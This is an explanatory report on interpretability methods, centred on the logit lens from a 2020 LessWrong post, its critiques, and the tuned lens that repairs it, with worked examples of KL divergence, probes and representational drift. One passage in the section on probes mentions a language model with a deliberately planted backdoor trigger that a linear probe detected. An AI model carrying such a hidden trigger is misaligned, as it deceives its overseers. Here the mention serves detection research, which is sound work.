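# The logit lens and other blog results that became standard interpretability tools

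## How a language model forms a prediction, and where interpretability results appear

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to pick words. Any such rules are somewhere in the hundreds of millions or billions of numbers set by training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, calls the result an interpretability gap, meaning the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

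Early work on some of the methods that researchers now use to narrow that gap appeared on web forums. A well-known example is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist described on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2020. A researcher can use it to read a language model's internal state partway through its computation as a guess about the next word. Other examples are steering vectors, which a researcher adds to a model's internal states to change its behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an internal state from a few active features out of many. All of these methods work on the internal states of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

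### From text to probabilities

Before a transformer processes text, a fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens available to it. *VASAE* (2026) gives the vocabulary sizes of two models that researchers often study, GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) with 50,257 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B with 128,256.

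Lincroft and colleagues use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model looks up the last token, "of", in an embedding matrix and retrieves a vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small then adds a second vector of the same length that represents the token's position, because, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains, the transformer has no built-in representation of word order. The sum, h_0, is the start of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and to which every layer adds its output. At this stage the vector encodes only "of" and its position, and nothing about Rome or monuments.

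The layers supply the rest. GPT-2 small has 12 of them and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and each makes two additions to the vector. The attention block brings in information from the residual streams at the same position and at earlier ones (a mask rules out later positions), so this is where facts about "Colosseum" can reach the position of "of". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. If a_k and m_k stand for what the attention block and the MLP of layer k add, the state after layer ℓ is

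h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

In GPT-2 small, the final state is the starting vector plus 24 additions. A layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its opposite. The vector has the same number of entries after every layer, so h_3 and h_12 have the same shape.

After the last layer, number L, the model turns the state into a prediction:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

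Here h_L is the residual stream vector at one position after all L layers, and norm is the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead.

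The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, the matrix contains about 38.6 million numbers. Multiplying W_U by the normalised state takes the dot product of each row with that state, which gives one score, called a logit, per token. A token gets a high logit when the state points in the direction of that token's row.

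Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The output p is the list of probabilities, one per token in the vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks a token from this list, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

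The model does this at every position in the prompt, so it also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "The Colosseum is", although a chat interface never shows these predictions. Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused the thirteen philosophy graduate students in their trial workshop, who had expected a single prediction at the end. In GPT-2 small, a ten-token prompt produces a grid of 120 states, one for each layer at each position, and most interpretability methods for language models start from some part of such a grid.

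Multiplication by W_U is linear, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum of contributions from the starting vector and each attention block and MLP. Normalisation complicates this sum because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant. Because every intermediate state has the same shape as the final one, the logit lens can apply the norm and W_U to h_3 just as the model applies them to h_12. The matching shapes make the multiplication possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting words mean anything.

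### KL divergence and probes

A guess taken from the middle of a model is a list of probabilities, and so is the model's final output. To say how far apart they are, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Rome" and "Paris", the final output P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an earlier guess Q gives them 0.5 each. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order has to be stated. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because P supplies the weights, the divergence is large when Q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under P, while errors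 on tokens that are very unlikely under P add little.

A probe answers a different sort of question. It is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's internal states. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the property is sentiment: the researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the language model, stores the state that each produces at some layer, trains a classifier on part of this collection and measures its accuracy on the remainder. The language model itself does not change. The simplest kind is the linear probe,

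ŷ = g(W_probe · h_ℓ + b_probe)

where ŷ is the predicted property, W_probe and b_probe are the numbers that training sets, and g turns the score into a prediction, for example a probability for each class.

A flexible enough probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of finding the answer in the state. To guard against this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the state contains the information, which later layers may not use. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes, a procedure called amnesic probing. A clear change is evidence that the model uses the information, but an unchanged output is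 only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden rule that made it misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The presence of this information is enough for an alarm, but not for an explanation of how the backdoor works.

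Ferrando and colleagues note that one can also treat W_U, which the model uses in its prediction step, as the weights of a probe whose classes are the vocabulary tokens. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, classes chosen beforehand and fresh training at each layer, whereas W_U comes with the model.

Researchers disagree about how much a method must establish before it counts as an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms behind a network's behaviour, guided by the belief that a human-understandable description exists. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the work to engage with a model's internals and also support causal claims. This normally means changing something inside the model and observing the effect. Activation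 patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another, meets that condition. Probes and other methods that only read a state do not meet it on their own.

### The places where results appear

LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a prominent advocate of AI safety, and AI has been a common topic on the site ever since. Members can post on almost any topic without a referee's review, and readers check posts after publication through comments and votes. Votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from members with more karma count for more. According to LessWrong's FAQ, readers should upvote what they want to see more of, so karma reflects what those readers wanted, which may overlap with correctness but is not a test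 of it. Moderators also feature about three posts a week and send them to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

The team that runs LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, with a second karma score that only people with Forum voting rights can change. Membership is selective, but members are not the only authors and act mainly as curators.

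LessWrong also runs an Annual Review, which it calls "kind of like our site's peer review process". It reviews posts when they are between one and two years old, so that early enthusiasm has had time to fade and flaws have had time to surface. The posts of 2020, for example, came up for review at the end of 2021. According to LessWrong's description of the process, a post needs two preliminary votes to enter the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Voters then have a limited number of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. On the scale in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. The practice continues, and LessWrong published the results for the posts of 2024 in February 2026. The review resembles refereeing in that people write critical assessments, but it starts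 long after publication, covers only what members choose to nominate, and ends in a vote on value without requiring anyone to verify an experiment.

A personal blog has none of these procedures. The author decides what to publish and can rewrite or delete it later, and readers check it only if they choose to.

Papers on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post manuscripts, look far more official than blog posts. Its moderators check that a submission is self-contained and relevant to its discipline, but they do not referee it or send the authors comments. After a flood of submissions, many of them AI-generated, arXiv recently began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, The Decoder reported. Authors who leave unchecked language-model output in a paper risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).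 However, arXiv still posts ordinary research papers without checking whether their conclusions follow.

Refereed conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, make that judgement. They play much of the role in machine learning that journals play in other sciences. Several referees read each submission, the authors reply, and the organisers accept or reject it. Referees can demand baselines, missing comparisons and clearer claims, but they seldom rerun the experiments. Workshops at these conferences apply less strict standards, and Barez and colleagues class workshop papers as unreviewed.

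The Transformer Circuits Thread, which fits none of these categories, is a web journal where the AI company Anthropic publishes its own interpretability research in long illustrated articles. The description of the transformer as a residual stream with additions draws heavily on a 2021 article in it. No outside editor decides what appears there. Work from large laboratories may have gone through substantial internal review, as Barez and colleagues say, but readers cannot see that process.

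One survey marks citations to refereed work in one colour and all others in a second, so an arXiv preprint gets the same colour as a blog post. Writing up a forum result as a preprint often adds experiments, but it doesn't add peer review. "Formal paper" can mean either a preprint or a refereed publication, so it matters which one a paper is.

### When a method is a standard tool

A method is a standard tool once researchers unconnected to its author use it without having to justify the choice. A post's karma doesn't measure this, since readers may admire a post without ever trying the method. Citations are better evidence, but a paper may cite a method only to criticise it or give historical background.

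Use by strangers is stronger evidence, which in a small field means not counting use by the author's colleagues and collaborators. Inclusion in shared software also counts for more, because it shows that somebody thought the method worth maintaining for others. Lincroft and colleagues name TransformerLens and NNsight as libraries that support this kind of research. Teaching material is a further sign. *Lenses*, a chapter for a university course by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), introduces students to the logit lens and gives its source as an anonymous blog post. The last part of the test is use without justification, which one checks by reading papers to see whether they argue for the method or only mention it briefly before the results.

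A method can meet every criterion and still mislead its users. For example, probes are among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, but researchers published results from them for years before advice on using them included random-label checks.

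## What the 2020 logit lens post did and found

In August 2020, nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about something the author had noticed while working with GPT-2 and had not seen described elsewhere. Its examples come from GPT2-XL, the largest version of the model, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream vector of 1,600 numbers. When nostalgebraist turned that vector into token scores before the final layer, for example after layer 12 or 33, the resulting words mostly made sense, except in some of the earliest layers.

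### The procedure

Applying the logit lens takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream vector h_ℓ after every layer ℓ at every position.
2. Take one of these vectors and apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. List the tokens with the highest logits, and apply softmax to get their probabilities.
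5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

As a formula, the lens is

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

At the last layer, the lens does the same calculation as the model, so it gives the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by writing the model's output as a function of h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, then setting those additions to zero.

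The derivation requires the state to be a plain sum. This holds in pre-LayerNorm transformers, where each attention block and MLP normalises its own copy of the vector and leaves the residual stream itself unnormalised. Some older designs normalise the stream after every addition. Belrose and colleagues note that pre-LayerNorm is by far the more common design among leading models, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) defines the lens only for that design.

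The version in the post differs from this formula only in leaving out LayerNorm's learned rescaling and shift after standardising the vectors. Later researchers usually apply the whole normalisation. The choice can change the order of the predicted tokens, because the learned rescaling multiplies each of the vector's 1,600 entries by a different amount. Dividing the whole vector by a single number changes how far ahead the top token is but not which token is on top.

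Unlike many newer models, GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both input and output, so the row that represents a token on the way in also scores it on the way out. When a commenter objected that the widely used Hugging Face code has two separate matrices, nostalgebraist pointed to the lines of OpenAI's original code that use the same variable twice, and to the matching equation in the first GPT paper. Because the matrix is shared, the lens can also decode the starting vector h_0, where it gives almost all the probability to the input token.

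The logit lens requires no training or labelled data. Applying it to one layer of GPT-2 1558M at one token position takes about 80 million multiplications, so applying it to all 48 layers there takes roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as running the model on that token.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a two-dimensional residual stream. Its unembedding rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and the example omits normalisation for simplicity. The residual stream state is (0.5, 1) after an early layer and (2, 1) after the last layer.

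| State | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Early: (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 1, −1.5 | 36%, 59%, 5% |
| Final: (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 73%, 27%, under 1% |

The guess moves from B to A because the layers between the two readings added (1.5, 0) to the state. This raised A's logit by 1.5, lowered C's by 1.5 and left B's at 1. B's probability still fell by more than half, because A's share grew. Someone who looked only at the probabilities could wrongly conclude that these layers had lowered B's logit.

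The example also shows two ways to measure how close an early guess is to the final one. The model's final choice, A, has rank 2 at the early layer. The KL divergence of the final distribution from the early one is about 0.42 bits. The post contains plots of both measures for GPT-2.

### GPT-2 on the GPT-3 abstract

The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI published that paper in 2020, after releasing GPT-2, so GPT-2 could not have memorised the passage in training. The plots show two consecutive stretches of ten tokens. Each column is a token position and each row is a layer, with only every second layer shown to save space. Each cell contains the lens's top guess, outlined if it matches the model's final guess.

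Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3", one was "000", which would make the name GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, while the actual text has "billion". The model's final output was also wrong in that case. The outlines, ranks and divergences in the post all compare a layer with the model's final output, so they measure how soon the model settles on an answer, not whether the answer is right.

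Each layer's top guess is only one of 50,257 scored tokens, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's final choice at each layer. By the middle layers, this token usually ranked near the top, although the order of the leading candidates could still change. The KL divergence between the final output and each layer's distribution also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. From these plots, nostalgebraist described a general trend in which the earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, later ones give shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improve. Some of these phases are missing for some tokens.

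The post described a few passages that its author chose and gave no averages over a larger sample. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, point out that it offered no quantitative evidence that guesses are refined. To supply some, they ran GPT2-XL and three newer models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. For most of the work they used the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the newer models, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Across the models, about 60% to 80% of the early top guesses had changed by the last layer. These results are consistent with later layers improving on shallow early guesses.

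It fits the nonsense phase less well. When Gupta and colleagues applied the plain logit lens, most of the top guesses from early layers fell outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They think the lens fails to decode these early states. Almost the whole vocabulary lies outside the top 1,000, so a nearly arbitrary guess will usually fall there. The nonsense in the early rows of nostalgebraist's plots may therefore come more from the lens than from GPT-2.

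In larger models, the convergence starts later than the post might suggest. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) repeated the KL comparison on Llama 3.1 70B with ten maths word problems. The divergence from the final output began to drop only around the middle of the network, where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's also began to rise. The lens alone can't show what the first half was doing, because a high divergence could mean either that the model had not yet formed a prediction or that the lens could not decode it.

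Csordás and colleagues therefore also made the model skip individual layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the prediction at the current position but had little effect on computations at later positions. This would be expected if those layers mostly adjust the current guess, and the result does not depend on the lens being accurate.

### The missing input and the "plasma" example

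In the KL plots, the state after the first layer already looked more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. The remaining changes were much smoother. The early jump surprised nostalgebraist most, who had expected a gradual change from early layers that resembled the input to late layers that resembled the output.

This led to the speculative claim that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". On this view, the model converts each token into a prediction almost at once, then refines it using the guesses at other positions, which are changing at the same time. It can't keep the input for long because it has a fixed number of layers in which to turn each token into a prediction of the next.

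If the input vanishes after one layer, it is hard to see how the model can copy a rare word from earlier in the text. To investigate this, nostalgebraist wrote a prompt that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the first time referring to a state of matter. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly in the lens until the last few layers, even though it had followed the same three words earlier in the prompt. In a second test, on text that repeated itself many times, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds.

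The post describes the model as scrambling the pattern away and recovering it later by another route, but the lens results have other possible explanations. Information about "plasma" could have stayed at the position of the word's first occurrence until a late attention block copied it to the final position. It could also have been at the final position earlier, in a form that W_U does not map to the word. In both cases, the lens would rank "plasma" poorly at the final position until the late layers. The example is therefore good evidence of when the word becomes readable, but weaker evidence of when the model first uses the repetition.

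Such a gap is consistent with a caveat near the start of the post, where nostalgebraist writes that the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The post explains that the method is called a lens because it is one way to extract information from the model's states, which probably contain other information that no list of token scores can show.

### Why intermediate states are readable at all

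A transformer's design does not guarantee that applying W_U to an intermediate state will give a meaningful result. nostalgebraist illustrated this with an imagined model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, and later layers could adjust for it, so the final predictions would be the same. The lens would still fail, because the intermediate vectors would be in the wrong coordinates for W_U.

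In the three-token example, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes the early state (0.5, 1) to (−1, 0.5). The lens now gives A 10%, B 45% and C 45%, though it gave C only 5% before the turn. The model still has the same information and could reach the same final answer by turning the vector back.

GPT-2 does not seem to do this, and nostalgebraist offered two reasons. The first is the residual connections. Because each layer only adds to the vector, leaving it unchanged is easiest. A direction that means "Rome" after layer 20 will tend to mean "Rome" after layer 21, unless training favors changing it. When a reader later asked why dimension 12 should stand for the same thing in every layer, another reader replied that the model has residual connections.

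The other reason is weight decay, a part of training that penalises large weights roughly in proportion to their squares. If a single layer needs a weight of 6 to make some change, the penalty is 36, but if three layers each make a third of the change with a weight of 2, the total penalty is 12. Weight decay therefore pushes the model towards changing its vector a little at a time, which would explain why the guesses develop gradually.

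The argument from residual connections follows from the architecture, but it describes a tendency, not a guarantee. The weight decay explanation is more tentative, since nostalgebraist did not compare models trained with and without it. Measurements of Llama 3.1 70B by Csordás and colleagues only partly support the idea that layers share the work evenly. They compared the size of each layer's contribution with the size of the residual stream it is added to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Weight decay has a different role in their explanation. The stream grows as layers add to it, so later layers would need larger weights to have the same relative effect, and weight decay discourages large weights.

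Neither reason explains the sudden loss of the input, as nostalgebraist noted. If layers tend to make small changes, the first one should not change the vector so much. One possibility nostalgebraist considered is that the token survives in another form. The state after layer 1 might encode "the kind of word that comes after plasma", from which later layers could recover the token "plasma". But nostalgebraist was unconvinced for two reasons. Each layer has its own weights, so each would have to learn this code separately. Early states should also look like simple guesses based on one word, but the lens gave odd words such as "Garland" about as often as such guesses. Gupta and colleagues found mostly common words in the same early layers using the tuned lens, which weakens the second objection but does not show that later layers recover the token this way.

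### What the comments changed

A reader called Gurkenglas found a problem with the KL plots. Besides being asymmetric, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from A to C can be large even when those from A to B and from B to C are both small. The post had described the distribution as jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly towards the output, but KL divergence does not measure distance along a path. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring every layer against both the input and the output.

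The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters a lot here because the starting vector, read through the lens, puts nearly all its probability on a single token. The original plots showed KL(final ‖ layer). If the final output gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and the starting vector gives it one in a trillion, that token alone contributes about 36 bits. Even a small change to the starting vector that gives "Rome" some probability would remove most of this, so a steep drop in the divergence after the first layer is a poor guide to how much of the input is gone.

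For the reverse comparison, KL(input ‖ layer), the calculation is much simpler. If the input distribution gives token x a probability of almost 1, the sum reduces to a single term:

KL(input ‖ layer) ≈ −log Q_ℓ(x)

where Q_ℓ(x) is the probability that the lens assigns to the input token at layer ℓ. A probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The measure is then just another way to ask how likely the input token still looks at each layer, and a plot of the token's rank answers nearly the same question.

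In an addendum to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist published both kinds of plot. The input comparison still jumped after the first layer, but by far less. Its values never reached 30, while those in the original comparison went well beyond 30 before nostalgebraist capped the colour scale at that value. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands. In a vocabulary of 50,257, a token ranked at random would have an average rank of about 25,000, so a rank of 1,000 suggests that some trace of the input remains.

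How much of the input token remained depended on the context. Three commas in the GPT-3 passage followed very different courses through the layers, even though they were the same token. In the "plasma" prompt, the first "plasma" stayed very well preserved. nostalgebraist guessed from this that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. The addendum also gives a counterexample. "G" and "PT" should have been surprising too when they first appeared in the GPT-3 passage, but they were not well preserved. nostalgebraist called this sense of what counts as well preserved "a wild guess".

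The addendum replaced the claim that the model discards its input with a weaker one, that the input fades quickly and unevenly. The overview at the top of the post still describes the inputs as converted at once into something very different, so someone who reads only that part will come away with the stronger claim. Only an edit note sends readers to the new section, which it credits to the two commenters.

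Other readers questioned how surprising the jump was. One argued that the biggest change should come in the first layer, because the starting vector reflects a single word and the first layer can draw on hundreds of words of context. This explains why the change is large, but not why the model would lose information about the word it started with. Another reader recalled earlier experiments in which models trained to fill in blanks partly lost a token's identity and then rebuilt it in the layers near the output, while models like GPT-2 did not.

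A third suggested training a linear model to recover the input from the states at each layer. This would help show whether the input survives within the model's guess or in directions that matter little to the output. nostalgebraist liked the idea, but doubted that any directions went unused, since the model has to fit some 50,000 tokens into 1,600 dimensions, and suggested that it probably does so with a very large number of vectors that are almost at right angles to one another. A later comment pointed out that Kao and colleagues had described essentially the same technique for the model BERT a few months earlier.

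### The notebook and its 2021 extension

With the post, nostalgebraist shared a notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs code in a web browser. Readers could enter their own text, choose which layers to display and look at examples that the post mentions only briefly. When Gurkenglas asked for a comparison with the input, nostalgebraist replied that the notebook already had a setting for it. Readers who doubted a plot could redo it in minutes without writing the code themselves.

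On 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist added a link to a new notebook that goes beyond the original post. It covers models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the GPT-Neo family, and examines the contributions of attention blocks and MLPs separately. It also contains a variant of the lens, because the original one fails on GPT-Neo, as it does on the later model BLOOM. As Belrose and colleagues write it, in this report's notation, the variant keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between ℓ and that one:

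LogitLens_ext(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))

Here F_L(h_ℓ) is what the last layer adds when given h_ℓ as input. Nostalgebraist wrote in an edit note that the variant helps dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful on GPT-Neo, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model's top guesses stayed unreadable until layer 21.

The plotting code is also available in a small library, *transformer-utils*, whose documentation refers users to the post for background. A user can draw the grid of guesses for GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, as logits or probabilities, with a single function call. The library can load a 2.7-billion-parameter model in a free Colab session with about 12 gigabytes of memory. A commenter later reported that changes to Hugging Face's software were interfering with the original notebook's code.

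## Why the logit lens fails and how the tuned lens repairs it

The 2021 notebook had shown that the plain logit lens fails on GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues found similar failures in other models and measured some of the causes. As a repair, they proposed the tuned lens, which corrects each vector with a trained map before unembedding it. They released their paper in March 2023 and last revised it in November 2025.

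### Repeated inputs and biased averages

In more than half the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the logit lens often gives the token the model has just read as its top guess. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", that guess would be "of". A researcher could mistake this for a prediction that the word will repeat, when the vector may still resemble the embedding it started from. Other layers of the same model give plausible next words, so the researcher can't tell in advance which kind of information the lens is showing.

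Belrose and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they call bias. They took the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token at layer ℓ and averaged it over a large sample of text. They did the same with the model's final probabilities and compared the two averages:

bias_ℓ = KL(average final distribution ‖ average lens distribution at layer ℓ)

If the final output gives "the" an average probability of 4% across the sample and the lens gives it 0.2%, the lens's bias is above zero. Errors that cancel out in the average don't add to the bias, so a lens could be wrong at every position and still have no bias.

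For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though the researchers kept the model's last layer in the lens, as in nostalgebraist's extended variant. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a typical token is about 16 times too low. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although the second model is 75 times larger. (The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models in many sizes for studies like this.) GPT-Neo is one of the models on which the logit lens does worst, so its bias may be much larger than GPT-2's.

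Bias matters because *interpreting GPT* presented the lens's successive outputs as a prediction that the model gradually improves. A forecaster who knows that her Monday forecast of rain for Saturday always rises by ten points during the week should add the ten points on Monday. Belrose and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the lens. If it always gives "the" too low a probability at layer 10, correcting that error produces a better prediction from the same layer, so the lens's output can't be the model's best prediction at that point. Part of the change from one layer to the next then comes from the bias shrinking rather than the prediction improving.

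### Representational drift

Belrose and colleagues argue that layers don't all use the same coordinates, so different layers may represent the same feature differently. They call this problem representational drift. If every layer did use the same coordinates, a constant correction would remove much of the bias.

In the three-token example, a quarter turn of the early state left the logit lens tied between B and C. Drift can also produce a confident wrong answer. If an earlier layer already has the final state, (2, 1), but in coordinates a quarter turn anticlockwise from the final ones, its state is (−1, 2) and its logits are −1, 2 and −1. The lens gives B 91%, and A and C less than 5% each, although the same information in the final coordinates gives A 73% and B 27%. A researcher would notice the gibberish that the lens produces on GPT-Neo, but might easily believe this wrong answer.

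To look for drift in real models, Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on text and computed a covariance matrix for each layer's vectors, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. They compared these matrices using a similarity measure that ignores the overall size of the vectors. At layer 4, two entries began to vary so much more than the rest that they dominated the comparison. Earlier work had called such entries "rogue dimensions" and shown that removing them can badly harm a model. Rogue dimensions can also distort the logit lens, for example when their large values make the final normalisation shrink all the other entries.

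With the two entries removed, the layers' covariance matrices became smoothly less similar as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's matrix also often differed sharply from those just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, which treats every state as if it came from the final layer.

This is indirect evidence of drift, because covariance also changes when a layer adds new information in the same coordinates, and it can stay the same when the coordinates change. For example, if the toy model's states were spread equally in every direction, a quarter turn would not change their covariance matrix. Better evidence comes from learning a change of coordinates and checking whether the guesses improve.

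### The translator and its training

The logit lens sets the remaining layers' additions to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that this choice is arbitrary, because the average addition may be far from zero. In the three-token example, the later layers added (1.5, 0) to the early state. If they added the same vector for every text, the logit lens would underrate A at every position. Adding a constant vector b_ℓ = (1.5, 0) before unembedding would correct this.

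A constant can't undo a rotation, so the tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, A_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer ℓ has its own translator, the pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ), while the normalisation and W_U are the model's own. According to the documentation of *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software library for the method, translators are needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. An affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by an addition) can reverse all of these changes as long as they lose no information.

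For the rotated state (−1, 2), the right translator has b_ℓ = (0, 0) and a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which turns vectors a quarter turn clockwise:

A_ℓ h_ℓ = (0·(−1) + 1·2, (−1)·(−1) + 0·2) = (2, 1)

The lens then gives A 73% and B 27% again.

Nobody tells the translator which way to turn. Training finds A_ℓ and b_ℓ by running the model on text and minimising the average of

KL(final distribution ‖ TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ))

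The model's own weights stay frozen. Every translator starts as the identity map, which leaves vectors unchanged, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. For the rotated state, the divergence starts at about 2.4 bits and falls to zero if the translator becomes the clockwise matrix. Many other matrices also send (−1, 2) to (2, 1), so training needs many different states to find one that works for all of them.

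The translators are trained to match the model's output, including its mistakes. For example, GPT-2 wrongly predicted what follows "model with 175". A probe trained on the actual text would have learned to favour "billion", while a translator learns to favour whatever GPT-2 predicted. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks, which is a known problem with probes.

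Training the translators takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens in total. A full set takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs, and Belrose and colleagues have released trained sets for the most commonly used models. For GPT-2 small, each translator has about 590,000 parameters, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have 38.6 million. When the researchers trained a new unembedding matrix for each layer, the matrices needed more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

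### Better predictions and less bias

The researchers compared the two lenses by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the actual next token. Lower is better, and a lens that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. They ran the comparison on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, each with 16.4 million tokens that were not used to train the translators.

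The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B it was better at every layer, and its results varied less between models. Its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was also much smaller. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens both with and without the model's last layer. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from including that layer, which is what nostalgebraist's extended variant does, and the two methods can be combined.

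The tuned lens was almost certain to achieve lower perplexity than the logit lens, because its training starts from the logit lens and adjusts it to match the model's final output. The size of the improvement still matters because it means a single affine map can recover much of the final prediction from states that the logit lens decoded as gibberish. But we can't tell from low perplexity whether the layer had already made that prediction or the affine map made it.

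### Whether the translator makes the prediction itself

In "The Colosseum is in the city of", an attention block might bring the information that the text is about the Colosseum to the position of "of" before any layer has computed which city that is. If a certain direction in the vector stands for "Colosseum", a translator could learn to turn it into the direction for "Rome". The tuned lens would then show "Rome" at a layer where the model has only computed "Colosseum". Training on the model's own output does not prevent this, because it discourages the lens from adding information that the whole model lacks, but not information that only layer ℓ lacks.

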